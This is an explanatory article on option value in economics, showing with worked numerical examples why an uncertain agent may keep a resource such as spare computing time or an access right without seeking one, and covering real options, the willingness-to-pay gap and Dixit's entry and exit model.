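# Option value and the asymmetry between acquiring and giving up resources under uncertainty

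## Holding, acquiring and giving up resources as options

Option value is the extra expected value that an agent gets from being able to choose after learning more, rather than having to commit now. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists developed the idea of option value to explain why it can be worth delaying a decision that is hard to undo, such as building a factory or clearing a forest. The same reasoning applies to resources, meaning anything that an agent can hold or give up and use for many purposes, such as money, computing time or access rights. It leads to an asymmetry in which an agent that does not know whether it will need a resource may have good reason to keep one it already has but not to acquire one.

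### A spare block of computing time

Suppose a computing centre assigns an agent a spare block of processor time by mistake. Nobody else is waiting for the block when the centre notices, so the centre lets the agent decide whether to return it today or keep it. The agent has no use for the block yet. Next month it will find out whether it has to rerun a large simulation, and it puts the chance of that at one in four.

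The figures in this example are invented. Doing the rerun on the block brings a net gain of 100 if it turns out to be necessary, and wastes 40 in preparation if it doesn't. The fee for keeping the block for the month, the holding cost (k), is 10. An agent that returns the block and then needs one must pay 80 for a replacement, which is the reacquisition cost (R). A block also costs 80 today.

If the agent keeps the block, it will run the job only if the job is necessary and will otherwise let the block go. Keeping the block is therefore worth a quarter of 100, or 25, minus the fee of 10, which leaves 15. If the agent returns the block, it can still buy a replacement when the need arises, for a gain of 100 − 80 = 20, so returning it is worth a quarter of 20, or 5. Keeping the block is worth 10 more than returning it. This difference is the agent's holding value (B), which is how much better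 off the agent is with the resource today than without it, counting all later choices.

The agent never went looking for a block because a block costs 80 and having one today is worth only 10 to it. Keeping a windfall (a resource the agent neither sought nor paid for) and not seeking one are both correct choices, since each has the highest expected value available given what the agent knows. These values are plain averages, so risk aversion plays no part. The agent would give up the block today to anyone who offered more than 10.

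### Calls, puts and hedges

In finance, a call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy an asset later at a set price, and a put option is the equivalent right to sell. A real option is the ability, without the obligation, to take a practical step such as buying, selling or discarding something. An agent that returns the computing block has a call option, because it can buy a replacement for 80 if it needs one. The 5 in the sum above is the value of that option. An agent that keeps the block has a poor put option, because it can give up the block next month but gets nothing for it.

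Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with an imaginary factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today has an expected net value of $300, so by the usual business-school rule the firm should build. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The flexibility to decide next year is therefore worth $86, which the firm gives up if it builds today. The firm should still build today if its only alternative is never to build.

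Acquiring a resource, then, uses up a call, but it can also create a put. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) models a firm that buys equipment in one period and can sell some of it, or buy more, in the next. The firm should buy until the expected return from one more unit, calculated as if the firm could never adjust its stock again, equals the unit's price plus the value of the call that the purchase extinguishes, minus the value of the put that it creates. Conversely, an agent that gives up a resource loses a put and gains a call.

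This matters for the claim that the agent would not have sought the block. If the agent buys a block today for 80 and cannot resell it, it loses 65 on average. If it could resell an unneeded block next month for the full 80, it would lose 5 on average. Good resale terms make an agent more willing to acquire. Greater uncertainty raises the value of both the put and the call, so its net effect on acquiring can go either way, as Abel and colleagues found. Under option theory, whether an uncertain agent is slow to acquire therefore depends on the prices at which it can later buy and sell.

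For the computing block, hedging means keeping several courses open because it is not yet known which will be best. In finance, it usually has the narrower meaning of taking a second position whose gains offset the losses on the first. Pindyck let the firm hedge in the financial sense by selling widgets in advance to cancel out the swings in the factory's value. Building today was still worth $300 and waiting was still better, because the advance sale removed the risk without preserving the choice of whether to build.

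### Why all three conditions are necessary

Option value gives an agent a reason to keep something only if the agent is uncertain, will learn something before a later choice, and would find the earlier choice costly to reverse. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, gave a very similar list for investment. Under uncertainty, a firm may come to regret a purchase; irreversibility means it cannot undo the purchase without cost; and the chance to wait lets it learn more, which makes regret less likely. The following are the expected values for the computing block when each condition is removed in turn.

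| Version of the case | Keep the block | Return the block | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 15 | 5 | Keep |
| No uncertainty: the agent knows it will need the block | 90 | 20 | Keep |
| No uncertainty: the agent knows it will not | −10 | 0 | Return |
| No learning before the job must run | −10 | 0 | Return |
| No cost of getting the block back | 15 | 25 | Return |

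Without uncertainty, the agent may still keep the block as part of a fixed plan, but being able to choose later adds no value. Someone who only saw the agent keep the block could not tell whether it was hedging or had a definite use in mind.

If the agent learns nothing before deciding whether to run the job, running it has an expected value of −5 (a quarter of 100 less three quarters of 40). The agent would therefore never run it, and would gain nothing by paying the fee. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the cost-benefit manual from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes the general point that there is nothing to gain from delay if waiting cannot resolve the ignorance. Partial information is enough, however, if it could change the later choice.

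An agent with no prospect of news may still keep the block. Had the chance of needing the rerun been one in two, running the job without knowing whether it was needed would have gained 30 on average, so the agent would have paid the fee of 10 to keep the block for its expected use alone. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates the value of being able to postpone a project into a part that comes from learning and a part that comes from still being able to carry out the project later, even with no new information.

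In the last row of the table, the agent can take the block back for free. The news is worth as much to the agent as before, but the agent no longer has to hold the block to act on it. It can return the block, save the fee, and take the block back if the need arises. With these figures, keeping the block is worthwhile only when a replacement costs more than 40.

Irreversibility is thus a matter of degree. Pindyck listed several reasons a purchase can be hard to undo. A steel plant is useful only to steelmakers, who will not want it when the steel industry is doing badly. Buyers pay less for used office equipment and vehicles, even when they are nearly new. Government controls can stop investors from moving their money. Resources can also be hard to acquire or regain, for different reasons. Abel and colleagues mentioned scarce land, limited natural reserves and permits in short supply. An access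 right that an administrator grants once and rarely renews is another example.

### Origins in conservation and investment

Economists first made this argument about land use. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's paper on what he called the "irreversibility effect" considered development that cannot be undone. A society that preserves a wild area today can still clear it next year, but one that clears it cannot restore it if it later proves valuable. Comparing the expected benefits of developing and preserving as if both choices were final ignores this difference and so undervalues preservation.

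Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and the decision maker learns the true benefits at the start of the second. Someone who has preserved the land, and who anticipates learning, expects to get the better of the two second-period outcomes whichever way the news falls. Someone who ignores the prospect of learning picks whichever option looks better on average and sticks to it. The option value is the difference:

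E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E stands for expected value and max for the larger of the two quantities. The difference is never negative, because choosing the better course in each case yields, on average, at least as much as committing to one course in advance. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. An agent that has kept the computing block can either run the job next month or let the block go. The first term is 25, since the agent has a one in four chance of gaining 100 and otherwise gains nothing. The second term is zero, since running the job blind loses money on average and letting the block go costs nothing. The option value is therefore 25, before subtracting the fee.

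Fisher stressed that this result does not depend on risk aversion. An older concept in environmental economics, also called option value, does depend on it and can be negative, so Arrow and Fisher called their measure "quasi-option value".

Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought the reasoning to a wide audience as a theory of how firms invest, centred on the value of waiting for "better (but never complete) information". Fisher argued that their option value was the same as the environmental one. In that account, the option to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting have value only in combination.

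Traeger agreed that the two values are related but showed that they differ. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's value is what waiting, with learning, adds over the best now-or-never choice. In the widget example, Dixit and Pindyck's value is the $86 given above. Quasi-option value is about $114, because a firm that waited a year and then built regardless of the price would have a project worth about $273, and learning raises that to $386. Option value can be large even when the reason to keep a resource is weak. In the computing block example, learning is worth 25 to an agent that keeps the block, but keeping it beats returning it by only 10, because the agent pays a fee to keep it and because an agent without the block can also learn and buy a replacement.

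Arrow, Fisher and Henry also study cases where giving up a resource is irreversible, which is a reason to keep it, while Dixit and Pindyck study cases where acquiring one is irreversible, which is a reason to wait. The agent with the computing block has both reasons, since a block is expensive to replace and impossible to resell.

### Reluctance, seeking and growth

Three claims about an agent are easy to confuse: that it is reluctant to give up resources, that it actively seeks them, and that its total holdings grow. None of these claims implies either of the others.

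Reluctance is resistance to giving up something an agent already has, while seeking is willingness to pay or take trouble to get something it lacks. The agent in the computing case is mildly reluctant, since it declines to return the block for nothing, but it does not seek at all. An agent can also seek without much reluctance. For example, a dealer who can resell goods at close to the purchase price will readily buy them and part with them. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same useful means, is mainly a claim about seeking, so an agent's refusal to hand back a windfall is weak evidence for it.

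Accumulation, or growth in total holdings, depends on how often new resources arrive, how long they last, and how fast the agent uses them up. These factors lie partly outside the agent. If nothing arrives, an agent that never gives anything away will hold a constant total, or a shrinking one if its processor time expires at the end of each month. In the model of Abel and colleagues, a firm that gets middling news about its prospects neither buys nor sells machines, so its stock is the same in the second period as in the first.

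## What an uncertain agent gains by holding a resource

Comparing the total for keeping the computing block with the total for returning it gave a holding value of 10. The same comparison leads to a general formula for the holding value B, which makes it easy to work out how B changes when a replacement gets more expensive, when disposal gets harder, or when the agent becomes less sure what the resource is worth.

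### The two-period formula

There are two periods, today and tomorrow. Today the agent either holds the resource, at a cost of k, or lets it go. Tomorrow it learns V, the value of using the resource from then on. V can be negative, because some resources turn into burdens. For example, the price of oil futures fell far below zero in April 2020, after lockdowns cut demand, so sellers were paying buyers to take the contracts (Choi, Kwak and colleagues, 2021, *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*).

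Disposal is free tomorrow. An agent that still has the resource will therefore use it if V is positive and discard it otherwise, which gives it the larger of V and zero. An agent that let the resource go can get it back for R, and will do so only if V is greater than R. The expected values of the two courses are:

Holding: −k + E[max(V, 0)]

Not holding: E[max(V − R, 0)]

B is the difference between them, and it simplifies to:

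B = −k + E[min(max(V, 0), R)]

If V is negative, neither agent uses the resource, so having kept it makes no difference. If V is between zero and R, the holder gains V, while the agent without the resource gains nothing because buying it back would cost more than it is worth. If V is above R, both agents use the resource, but the holder is better off by R because the other agent had to pay that much to buy it back.

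The holder can dispose of the resource if V turns out to be negative, so the holder loses at most k. The later benefit of having kept it is at most R, because an agent who had given it up could buy a replacement at that price. For the computing block, V is 100 with probability one quarter and −40 otherwise, R is 80 and k is 10. The formula therefore gives 80/4 − 10 = 10, as found earlier.

The formula uses three simplifying assumptions: the agent cares only about its average gain, values a gain tomorrow as much as a gain today, and learns V whether or not it holds the resource. A resource that is also useful today has a lower k, which may be negative.

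### An unrequested access right

Suppose an archive gives a research group access it didn't ask for. The archive has a 0.2 probability of containing records the group needs, in which case V is +10. Otherwise V is −5, because the group would have to maintain secure systems for data it doesn't need. Keeping the access until tomorrow costs 1. These figures are also invented.

If the group had to make a final decision today, it would give up the access. The average of V is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, and the fee brings the total to −3, while giving up the access yields zero.

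Now suppose the group can give up the access tomorrow at no cost but can never get it back. If the news is bad, the group loses only the fee, so B is −1 + 0.2 × 10 = +1. The group should keep the access, even though the average of V is still −2.

This improvement from −3 to +1 has two parts, which match those Traeger distinguished. Being able to surrender the access tomorrow adds 2 even if no news is coming, because the group would surrender it and lose 1 rather than 3. Learning V before deciding adds another 2. Without the news, the group would do better to give up the access today and save the fee.

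The answer changes again if the group can reapply. At a reapplication cost of 4, B is −1 + 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, so the group should let the access go. If it later needs the records, it will pay 4 and still gain 6. The break-even reapplication cost is 5, because a one in five chance of paying 5 has an expected cost of 1, the same as the fee for keeping access.

That last calculation assumes the group will learn what is in the archive even if it gives up its access. If only those with access can find out, a group that gave it up would face an average V of −2 tomorrow and would never pay 4 to return. Giving up access would then be worth zero and keeping it would be worth +1, so the group should keep it even if reapplying costs 4.

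Free disposal matters just as much. If giving up the resource can't be reversed, a surrender fee of 1.25 tomorrow would reduce B from +1 to zero, because the group has a 0.8 chance of paying it. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) has a similar result for a buyer who chooses between a familiar product and an unfamiliar one and can later exchange the unfamiliar one at a cost. A higher exchange cost makes the buyer more likely to pick the familiar product and leads the buyer to gather more information before the initial choice.

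None of this gives the group much reason to seek access. Suppose the archive sold access instead of granting it, and only today. Holding access is worth 1 to the group, so it should pay at most 1. It should decline at a price of 3 but keep the same access if it received it for free, even though its beliefs and aims are the same in both cases. The same goes for any resource whose holding value lies between zero and today's price.

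The case for buying access today would be even weaker if the agent could buy it tomorrow at the same price. B can never exceed R − k, so the agent would always do better to wait, provided that holding the access costs something.

### How resale and repurchase prices change the incentive

In the two-period model of Abel and colleagues, a firm can later buy machines at one price or resell them at a lower one. Each extra machine earns less than the one before. When business is bad, the firm sells machines until the last one it keeps earns as much as the resale price. When business is good, it buys machines until the last one earns as much as the purchase price. The later value of one more machine therefore has a floor at the resale price and a cap at the purchase price.

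The holding value of the access right divides into a commitment value, a put and a call, just as the value of a machine does in that model. With reapplication at 4, the parts are:

- −3, the value of committing today to keep the access for good;
- +4, the value of the put, since surrendering the access avoids a loss of 5 with probability 0.8;
- −1.2, for the call that the group forgoes by keeping the access, since it would otherwise have a 0.2 chance of paying 4 for something worth 10.

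They add up to −0.2, as before. Being able to dispose of a resource later raises the incentive to hold it now, and being able to acquire it later lowers that incentive.

The effect of each price depends on how likely the agent is to trade at it. Raising the reapplication cost from 4 to 5 adds 0.2 to B, because the group has a 0.2 chance of reapplying. A promise to pay the group 1 tomorrow for access it no longer wants would add 0.8, because the group has a 0.8 chance of accepting. Abel and colleagues proved the same for a firm, apart from a discount for time. A small rise in the later resale price raises the value of a machine today in proportion to the chance that the firm will sell, and a small rise in the later purchase price raises it in proportion to the chance that the firm will buy.

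Abel and colleagues showed that uncertainty and irreversibility, which earlier work had used to explain firms' hesitation to invest, are not sufficient to cause it. A firm that can neither resell its machines nor buy more later has no options, so it should compare average returns with the price, however uncertain those returns are. If it cannot resell but can buy later, it should buy less now than average returns alone would justify. If it can resell but can never buy again, it should buy more. Hesitation therefore comes from the chance to buy later. Irreversibility contributes by removing the option to resell (the put), which would have encouraged the firm to buy now.

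The group that can surrender its access but never regain it resembles the firm that can resell its machines but never buy again. In the model of Abel and colleagues, machines never have a negative return, so a put with a resale price of zero is worthless. But the access right can become a burden, so the ability to give it up for nothing is worth 4.

Dixit and Pindyck extended the analysis to a firm that can buy or sell capacity at any time while demand fluctuates. In their main numerical case, a unit of capacity initially costs 3 to buy and sells for 1, and the firm expects these prices to change. They calculated how high demand must be before the firm buys another unit and how low demand must fall before the firm sells one.

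| Expected price changes | Firm buys when demand reaches | Firm sells when demand falls to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59 | 0.098 |
| Purchase price rises at a rate of 20% | 3.07 | 0.084 |
| Purchase price rises at a rate of 40% | 2.47 | 0.084 |
| Resale price falls at a rate of 20% | 6.72 | 0.246 |
| Purchase price rises and resale price falls, both at 20% | 3.14 | 0.201 |

If the firm expects the purchase price to rise by 20%, it buys at less than half the level of demand it would otherwise require. It is just as uncertain about demand as before, but waiting is less attractive because the unit will cost more later. An uncertain agent may therefore have good reason to seek out a resource it expects to become scarce, which is a significant exception to the picture of an agent that merely keeps what it is given.

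A falling resale price makes the firm sell sooner, at a demand of 0.246 rather than 0.098. It barely affects buying because, as Dixit and Pindyck explained, when demand is high enough for the firm to buy, it is unlikely to fall to the selling point in any reasonable time. For the same reason, a rising purchase price makes the firm only slightly slower to sell.

### When greater uncertainty raises or lowers the holding value

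To test whether an agent that knows less about a resource gains more by holding it, one has to increase the uncertainty without making the resource better or worse on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, defined such a change, the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the average. They proved that this is equivalent to adding random noise with an average of zero, and to making the distribution less attractive to everyone who is averse to risk.

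The proof shows that a spread never raises the expected value of a function whose graph bends downwards, as a risk-averse person's utility does. The reverse holds for a function that bends upwards. The later value in the formula for B, min(max(V, 0), R), bends in both directions. As V increases, it stays flat at zero, bends upwards as V passes zero, rises in a straight line, and bends downwards when V reaches R. Spreading outcomes around the floor therefore raises B, and spreading them around the cap lowers it. The agent remains indifferent to risk, since both bends come from the chance to dispose of the resource or buy it back.

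Suppose R is 10, k is 1, and V takes one of two equally likely values. The table shows B for a narrow spread, where V is 1 above or below its average, and for a wide spread, where V is 5 above or below.

| Average of V | B with the narrow spread | B with the wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the floor) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 (halfway) | 4 | 4 |
| 10 (at the cap) | 8.5 | 6.5 |

At the floor, greater uncertainty means the agent should keep a resource it would otherwise release, because the upside grows from 1 to 5 while disposal still limits the downside to zero. At the cap, the downside grows, but the extra upside gives a holder no advantage, because an agent without the resource could buy it for 10 and get the same upside. If the holding cost were 8 instead of 1, the bottom row would read 1.5 and −0.5, and greater uncertainty would favor releasing the resource instead of keeping it.

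There is an exact rule when V follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Choi and colleagues review the option-pricing model that Louis Bachelier devised in 1900, which allows prices to go negative. If V has mean m and standard deviation s, the model gives the expected value of a call with exercise price K as:

E[max(V − K, 0)] = s × [d × N(d) + n(d)], where d = (m − K)/s

Here n is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and N is the area under the curve to the left of d. The holding value is the difference between two such calls, one with an exercise price of zero and one with an exercise price of R, less k. A small increase in s raises the value of each call at the rate n(d), so it changes B at the rate:

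n(m/s) − n((m − R)/s)

The bell curve is highest in the middle, so this rate is positive when m is closer to zero than to R. More uncertainty therefore raises the holding value if the average of V is below half the reacquisition cost, and lowers it if the average is above half.

For example, with R at 10 and k at 1, raising s from 2 to 6 increases B from −0.83 to 0.47 when m is −2, but reduces it from 6.83 to 5.73 when m is 8. As s keeps growing, B approaches 4 in both cases, because V almost always falls below zero or above R, with nearly equal chances, and the later value averages about half of R. If the agent can never get the resource back, the later value has no cap, and more uncertainty always raises B.

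Greater uncertainty can also have no effect. With reapplication at 4, the access right could be worth +10 or −5, both outside the range from zero to 4. Changing these values to +20 and −7.5 leaves the average at −2 and B at −0.2, because with either pair of values the group would reapply after good news and do without access after bad news. Abel and colleagues called this the "Goldilocks principle", meaning that only changes in the likelihood of news that is neither too hot nor too cold affect the incentive to invest.

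Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, considered an investor who must either commit to a project that can never be undone or wait a period for more information and face a higher building cost. The investor should commit only if the cost of waiting exceeds the expected loss from finding out next period that committing was a mistake. That loss depends only on how likely bad news is and how bad it would be. Making the good news better does not encourage the investor to commit now, because an investor who waits can still build the project after hearing it.

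The reverse is true for an agent deciding whether to give up something it can never recover. If giving up the resource is permanent, B would still be +1 even if the −5 were −500, because the research group can give it up tomorrow if the news is bad. Good news counts in full, so B would rise to 3 if the +10 became +20. Abel and colleagues described the corresponding case for a firm that can never expand as a "good-news principle". A resource with poor average prospects can be worth keeping for an unlikely but large benefit, provided the agent can still get rid of it with little loss.

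Whether greater uncertainty raises or lowers what an agent gains by holding a resource depends on how the resource's likely values compare with the terms on which the agent can dispose of it or buy it back. For firms buying equipment, the direction of the effect is an empirical question. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, a working paper from the 1990s, tested it on a panel of American manufacturers and found that greater uncertainty went with lower investment, as theories of irreversible investment predict. It found no sign of the opposite effect, which could arise if the returns on extra capital rose more in good times than they fell in bad ones. The tests concerned new investment, so they don't show how uncertainty affects firms' willingness to give up equipment they already own.

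## Why a hedging agent neither buys nor sells

An agent that can trade either today or tomorrow has to compare trading now with making the same trade a day later and with not trading at all. If the agent is uncertain and expects news, the highest price at which it buys now (its buying limit) therefore differs from the lowest price at which it sells now (its selling limit). The buying limit can be far below the item's expected value, and the selling limit far above it.

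### Two limits for one item

Suppose using an item is worth 1 today. Using it tomorrow will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances, and the agent will find out which in the morning, whether or not it owns the item. The discount factor is 0.8, so a gain of 1 tomorrow counts as 0.8 today. The item's price is p on both days. An agent that buys the item cannot resell it, and one that sells it cannot buy it back. These figures are again invented.

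The item's expected value is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. If today were the only chance to trade, the agent would buy at any price below 5 and sell at any price above it.

But the agent can also trade tomorrow. If it buys now, its expected gain is 5 − p. If it waits, it misses today's use but buys tomorrow only if the item turns out to be worth 10, for an expected gain of 0.8 × ½ × (10 − p), or 4 − 0.4p. The two are equal when:

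5 − p = 4 − 0.4p, which gives p = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67

An agent that already has the item gets p if it sells now. If it keeps the item, it has today's use, and tomorrow it either uses the item for 10 or sells it for p. Keeping is therefore worth 1 + 0.8 × (½ × 10 + ½ × p), or 5 + 0.4p. Selling and keeping are equally good when:

p = 5 + 0.4p, which gives p = 5/0.6 ≈ 8.33

The agent's inaction band, the range of prices or conditions in which it neither acquires a resource it lacks nor gives up one it has, runs from 1.67 to 8.33. At a price of 5, for example, buying the item now gains nothing on average, while waiting is worth 2, so an agent without the item does not buy. Selling now brings in 5, while keeping the item is worth 7, so an agent that has the item does not sell, even if it received it free. In both cases the agent hedges by holding off on its one trade until it knows which way to make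 it.

The band disappears if the agent knows that tomorrow's use will be worth 5. At a price p below 5, buying today gains 5 − p and buying tomorrow gains only 0.8 times as much, so the agent buys today. At a price above 5, selling today brings in p, which is more than the 1 + 0.8p from using the item today and selling it tomorrow, so the agent sells today. Both limits are then 5, although the item's expected value hasn't changed.

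Two uncertain agents like this would not trade today. The one who owns the item wants at least 8.33 for it, and the other will pay at most 1.67. The item stays with whoever happened to get it, at least until the news arrives.

### The cost of commitment

The economists Jinhua Zhao and Catherine Kling derived this gap in general in *Real Options and the WTP/WTA Disparity* (1998). WTP, or willingness to pay, is the buying limit, and WTA, or willingness to accept, is the selling limit. Zhao and Kling modelled an agent that is uncertain what a good is worth to it, expects a signal about the value in the next period, and can trade in either period. The agent is indifferent to risk and values the good the same whether or not it owns it, so the gap comes only from the timing of the decision.

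Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Willingness-to-Pay, Compensating Variation, and the Cost of Commitment*, called the two halves of the gap "commitment costs". An agent that buys now gives up the chance to avoid a bad purchase, and it wants a lower price in return. An agent that sells now gives up the chance to avoid a sale it would regret, and it wants a higher price. When trades are final, the commitment cost of buying is:

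[b / (1/δ − g)] × (average value − average value after bad news)

Here b is the chance of news bad enough to stop the agent from buying, g is the chance of any other news, and δ is the discount factor. For the item above, the formula gives 0.5/(1.25 − 0.5) × (5 − 0) = 3.33, which lowers the buying limit from 5 to 1.67. As with Bernanke's investor, only the possibility of bad news makes a buyer hesitate. The cost of selling has the same form, with good news in place of bad, and here it is also 3.33.

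A commitment cost is a reduction in the price on both days. Zhao and Kling contrasted this with a discount for today only, using the example of a woman who wants a painting but would like an art dealer's opinion first. If the price of the item above is 5, a discount of 2 that expires tonight is enough to make the agent buy, since the agent then gains 2 whether it buys today or waits. A permanent cut has to be 3.33, because it also lowers the price of buying later. Zhao and Kling equated the temporary discount with quasi-option value.

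Their theory adds two conditions to the three that option value requires (uncertainty, learning and a cost of reversal). The agent must be at least somewhat willing to wait, and it must be under pressure to name a price before it would choose to. The gap grows as any of the five conditions becomes stronger.

#### When reversal becomes harder

Suppose the agent can undo today's trade tomorrow at the same price, but must pay a fee. The limits for the item above then depend on the fee as follows.

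| Fee for undoing the trade | Buying limit | Selling limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 1.67 or more | 1.67 | 8.33 |

A modest fee for undoing a trade is enough to produce the full gap between the agent's buying and selling prices. Once the fee reaches 1.67, an agent that has traded at its limit price would never pay to undo the trade, so the trade is effectively final.

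With no fee, the agent can hold the item for one day at a time. Holding it for a day ties up p, which costs the agent 0.2p, and provides use worth 1. The agent should therefore hold the item at any price below 5, however uncertain tomorrow's use may be. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) found the same rule for fully reversible investments. A firm should make such an investment once the project's net cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the money.

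Zhao and Kling proved that a higher cost of returning a good lowers the most an agent will pay for it, and that a higher cost of buying it back raises the least the agent will accept for it. In their model, the agent learns what the good is worth as soon as it trades, so it can buy the good to find out its value and then decide whether to return it. The agent may therefore be willing to pay more than the good's average value if returning it is cheap. Zhao and Kling saw this as one reason for shops to offer money-back guarantees and trial periods.

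#### When delay becomes harder

The gap narrows if the agent loses more by waiting. Suppose the discount factor for the item falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and today's use becomes worth 2.5, so that the expected value is still 5. The limits are then 3.33 and 6.67. An agent that gives no weight to tomorrow's gains has no gap. Zhao and Kling's examples are desperate last-minute shoppers and hungry tourists. An agent that loses nothing by waiting has the widest possible gap, and its limits are the lowest and highest values the item could have, here 0 and 10.

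Less reliable news has a similar effect to impatience. If tomorrow brings only a forecast that is right four times in five, and the agent must make its final choice on that basis, the limits are 3 and 7. Waiting is less valuable because the agent may still make the wrong choice.

The agent also cannot delay if the chance to trade later disappears. Both limits then return to 5, because there is nothing to wait for. Zhao and Kling pointed out that limited-time offers work partly in this way. A buyer who cannot get the same low price next week is willing to pay more today.

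If someone presses an agent for a price today, while it can still trade elsewhere tomorrow, the agent will pay at most 1.67 for the item and sell it for no less than 8.33. A day later, knowing the item's value, it would name the same price for buying and selling. Zhao and Kling suggested that this happens in experiments, where people often ask more for a good than they would pay for it. They expected the gap to be small in ordinary markets, because people there choose when to trade and can keep gathering information until it is no longer worth the trouble.

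The theory therefore predicts little or no gap for goods that people know well or need urgently. The gap in the example is wide because the news removes all the uncertainty and the agent loses little by waiting a day.

### Dixit's firm and a moving price

The two-day example ends when the news arrives, but in many markets there is always more news to come. *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a 1982 working paper, studied an irreversible project whose costs and benefits both fluctuate indefinitely. It showed that, for reasonable figures, waiting until the benefits are twice the cost may be best. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, instead let the firm leave and re-enter the market as often as it liked.

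The firm in this model can produce one unit of output per year at an operating cost of w. It pays R to enter the market and L to leave it. If it leaves and later returns, it pays R again, so R is also its reacquisition cost. The interest rate is r.

The output price, P, follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random walk in percentage terms. The trend μ sets the average percentage change over any short period, and the volatility σ sets the spread. The firm always knows the current price but cannot predict the next change. The trend must be lower than the interest rate, or the value of producing forever would be infinite.

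Dixit treated an idle firm and an active firm as assets that are call options on each other. An owner can pay R to exchange an idle firm for an active one, or L to exchange an active firm for an idle one. Each exchange includes the option to change back, so valuing either firm requires valuing the other.

Let V₀(P) be the value of an idle firm when the price is P, and V₁(P) the value of an active one. While the firm stays in one state, its value must give its owner the same average return as money earning interest at r. This leads to two equations:

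Idle: ½σ²P²V₀″ + μPV₀′ = rV₀

Active: ½σ²P²V₁″ + μPV₁′ + P − w = rV₁

One prime denotes the slope of the value with respect to price, and two primes denote its curvature. The terms on the left that contain V₀ or V₁ give the average rate at which the firm's value grows as the price moves. Curvature matters because a value that bends upwards gains more from a rise in price than it loses from an equal fall. The active firm also earns its profit, P − w.

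The solutions have the form:

V₀ = D × Pˣ

V₁ = P/(r − μ) − w/r + C × P⁻ʸ

D and C are constants still to be found, and the powers x and y depend on r, μ and σ. The idle firm has no income, so its only value is the option to enter, which approaches zero as the price does. For the active firm, the first two terms are what it would be worth if it could never leave. The last term is the value of the option to leave, which approaches zero as the price becomes very high.

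We still need to find the entry trigger P_H, the price at which an idle firm enters, and the exit trigger P_L, the price at which an active firm leaves. Two conditions apply at each trigger.

| | Value matching | Smooth pasting |
|---|---|---|
| At the entry trigger P_H | V₁ − V₀ = R | V₁′ = V₀′ |
| At the exit trigger P_L | V₁ − V₀ = −L | V₁′ = V₀′ |

Value matching means that what the firm gains by switching at the trigger equals what it pays, so the firm is indifferent. Smooth pasting means that the firm could not do better by choosing a slightly different trigger. Suppose that, at the entry trigger, the value of an active firm were rising faster with the price than that of an idle firm. The firm could then wait a moment, enter if the price went up, and stay out if it went down. Over a very short time, the random movement in the price is much larger than the profit or interest lost by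 waiting, so the firm would gain by waiting. The trigger can be best only if the two values rise with the price at the same rate there.

This gives four equations in the four unknowns C, D, P_H and P_L. They have no simple solution in symbols, but a computer can easily solve them.

### How wide the band is

In Dixit's central numerical case, the operating cost is 1, the entry cost is 4 and leaving is free. The interest rate is 2.5%, and the price has no trend and a volatility of 10% a year. A firm that expected the price never to change would enter at 1.10, which covers the operating cost and 0.10 of interest on the entry cost, and would leave below 1.00. A firm facing this volatility enters only when the price reaches 1.47 and leaves only when it falls to 0.77.

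At a price of 1.20, an idle firm does better to wait than to enter, even though a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours entering. An active firm makes a profit of 0.20 a year, which is worth 8 if earned forever, twice the entry cost of 4. The option to leave adds 5.54, making an active firm worth 13.54. But an idle firm is already worth 10.59, because it can enter later if the price rises and stay out if it falls. Entering would therefore raise the firm's value by only 2.96, which is less than the entry cost.

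When the price is below 1.00, an active firm loses money on every unit. If the price stayed at 0.90 forever, these losses would cost the firm 4. It still stays in business because it is worth 5.28 active and only 4.74 idle. If it left and the price recovered, it would have to pay the entry cost again to return.

Dixit found that the effect is significant even when sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover, are small. The table below gives the triggers that solve Dixit's equations for several combinations of entry cost and volatility, with the other values as in the central case.

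| Entry cost | Volatility | Firm enters at | Firm leaves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.78 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 1.07 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the entry cost is only 4% of a year's operating cost, and the interest on it is a thousandth of the operating cost. Yet the firm doesn't enter until the price is 7% above the operating cost, and doesn't leave until it is 6% below. Cutting the entry cost by 99% narrows the band by only about four fifths, because a firm with a very narrow band would cross it often and keep paying the entry cost, while entering or leaving slightly late loses very little. When sunk costs are low, the band's width is roughly proportional to their cube root, so the band shrinks much more slowly than the costs do.

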